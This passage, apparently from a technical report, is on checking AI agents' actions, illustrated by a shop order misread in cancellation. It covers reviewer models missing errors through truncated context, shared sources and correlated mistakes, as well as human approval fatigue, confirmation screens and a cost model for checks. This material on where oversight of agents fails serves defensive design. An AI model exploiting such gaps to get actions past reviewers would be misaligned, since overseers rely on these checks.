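These tests measured rule violations, such as booking without the customer's consent. The PolicyGuard reviewer is unlikely to find a misreading of a long tool response, because it receives at most 1,500 characters of any message. The list of 50 orders is about 6,250 characters long, so most of the orders would be missing from the reviewer's prompt.

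A reviewer shown the whole list would still have to tell apart the same two near-identical records, and its context would probably include the agent's statement that 48213970 is the Leeds order. If the reviewer is the same model as the agent, it is likely to have the same difficulty.

Even different models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they improve. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open-weight models on the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models, where independent errors would give zero. None of these studies used long tool responses, so the correlation between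 models' errors on them is unknown.

However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether agents' work met written criteria, their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the code and documents found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by another found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

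The sources a reviewer reads may matter more than which model does the reviewing. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a reviewer that gave an incorrect ranking a score of 0.9998 after checking it against the first agent's own records, which contained the same mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of payment approvals in which every reliable way of fooling the reviewers used a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can find its own errors if it concentrates on one claim and looks up the source again.

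For the cancellation, the reviewer should therefore get the employee's request and a fresh copy of order 48213970, without the list or the agent's explanation. The reviewer then has to compare "Leeds" with "Cardiff" in two short texts, which is far easier than finding the right record among 50.

### Asking the user

A confirmation message should describe the order, because an employee can't tell from "Cancel order 48213970?" whether it is the right one. "Cancel the desk lamp order of M. Lopez, Cardiff, and refund 89.00?" lets the employee see the mistake. Software has to fill in these details from the current record, because an agent that has confused the customers would write "Leeds" instead of "Cardiff". The approval should also apply only to that exact call. In LeanGuard, a confirmation is valid once, for the same arguments and the same version of the data.

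*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for example by sending an auditor raw invoice data instead of totals.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
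| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The difference in unsafe approvals between the last two screens could be due to chance. The results probably overstate how well all four screens work, since people who see an unsafe request half the time have good reason to read carefully.

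People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are fine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts, but doesn't give its false alarm rate. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful.

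*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, the user had turned approvals off, and in 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may do so out of habit or fatigue rather than trust.

Displaying a distinguishing detail can help without adding a prompt. Doctors sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record, though they choose the right patient more than 99.9% of the time. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered 2.56 million orders, found fewer such errors when the record displayed the patient's photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*,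 found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of a likely wrong-patient order in a children's hospital system. Neither study assigned the photographs at random, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the effect. For the shop, the equivalent would be a large "Cardiff" next to the customer's name.

### Which check catches which error

The entries in this table follow from how each check works. No experiment has tried all of them on the same misreadings.

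| Check | Wrong count | Wrong entity | Wrong identifier | Stale value | Part taken for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and format | No | No | If malformed | No | No |
| Number seen earlier | No | No | If garbled | No | No |
| Ownership | No | If the customer ID doesn't come from the agent | If it is another customer's order | No | No |
| Version, held by the harness | No | No | No | If the record changed after the last read | No |
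| Current record compared with the request | No | If the request tells the records apart | Same | If the call includes the value | No |
| Second model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | If it gets current data | If it sees the total |
| Confirmation with details | No | If the user reads it | If the user reads it | If the user knows what to expect | No |

Two columns are almost empty because a cancellation call contains no count. The agent reports the number of open orders in a message, which never passes through these checks. Counting in code and returning the total with each page protect better against the two errors those columns cover.

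### Checking only some actions

The usual answer to the cost of checking is to keep the expensive checks for actions that can't be undone. A check is worth running when

p · d · L > c + f · b

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the share of wrong actions the check stops, L the loss from a wrong action, c the cost of the check, f its false-alarm rate and b the cost of a false alarm.

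Suppose one cancellation in a thousand is wrong and costs the shop 89.00. A confirmation that stops 76% of the wrong ones, as the best screen did, saves about 0.07 per cancellation. If the employee who reads it earns 20 an hour, 33 seconds of reading costs about 0.18, not counting false alarms. The confirmation saves more than it costs only when a wrong cancellation costs more than about 240. The software checks cost almost nothing to run, so a shop can apply them to every cancellation as long as they rarely block a correct one.

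Fewer prompts may also make people read the remaining ones more carefully, though none of these studies tested that directly. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents let the user inspect the result only after the whole task is finished, which is too late to stop a deletion or a payment.

It is hard to know in advance which actions are irreversible, because the same deletion can be easy to undo through one interface but not through another, as in the PocketOS case. A rule that covers only tool calls also leaves out disclosures, which an agent can make in a message without calling a tool.
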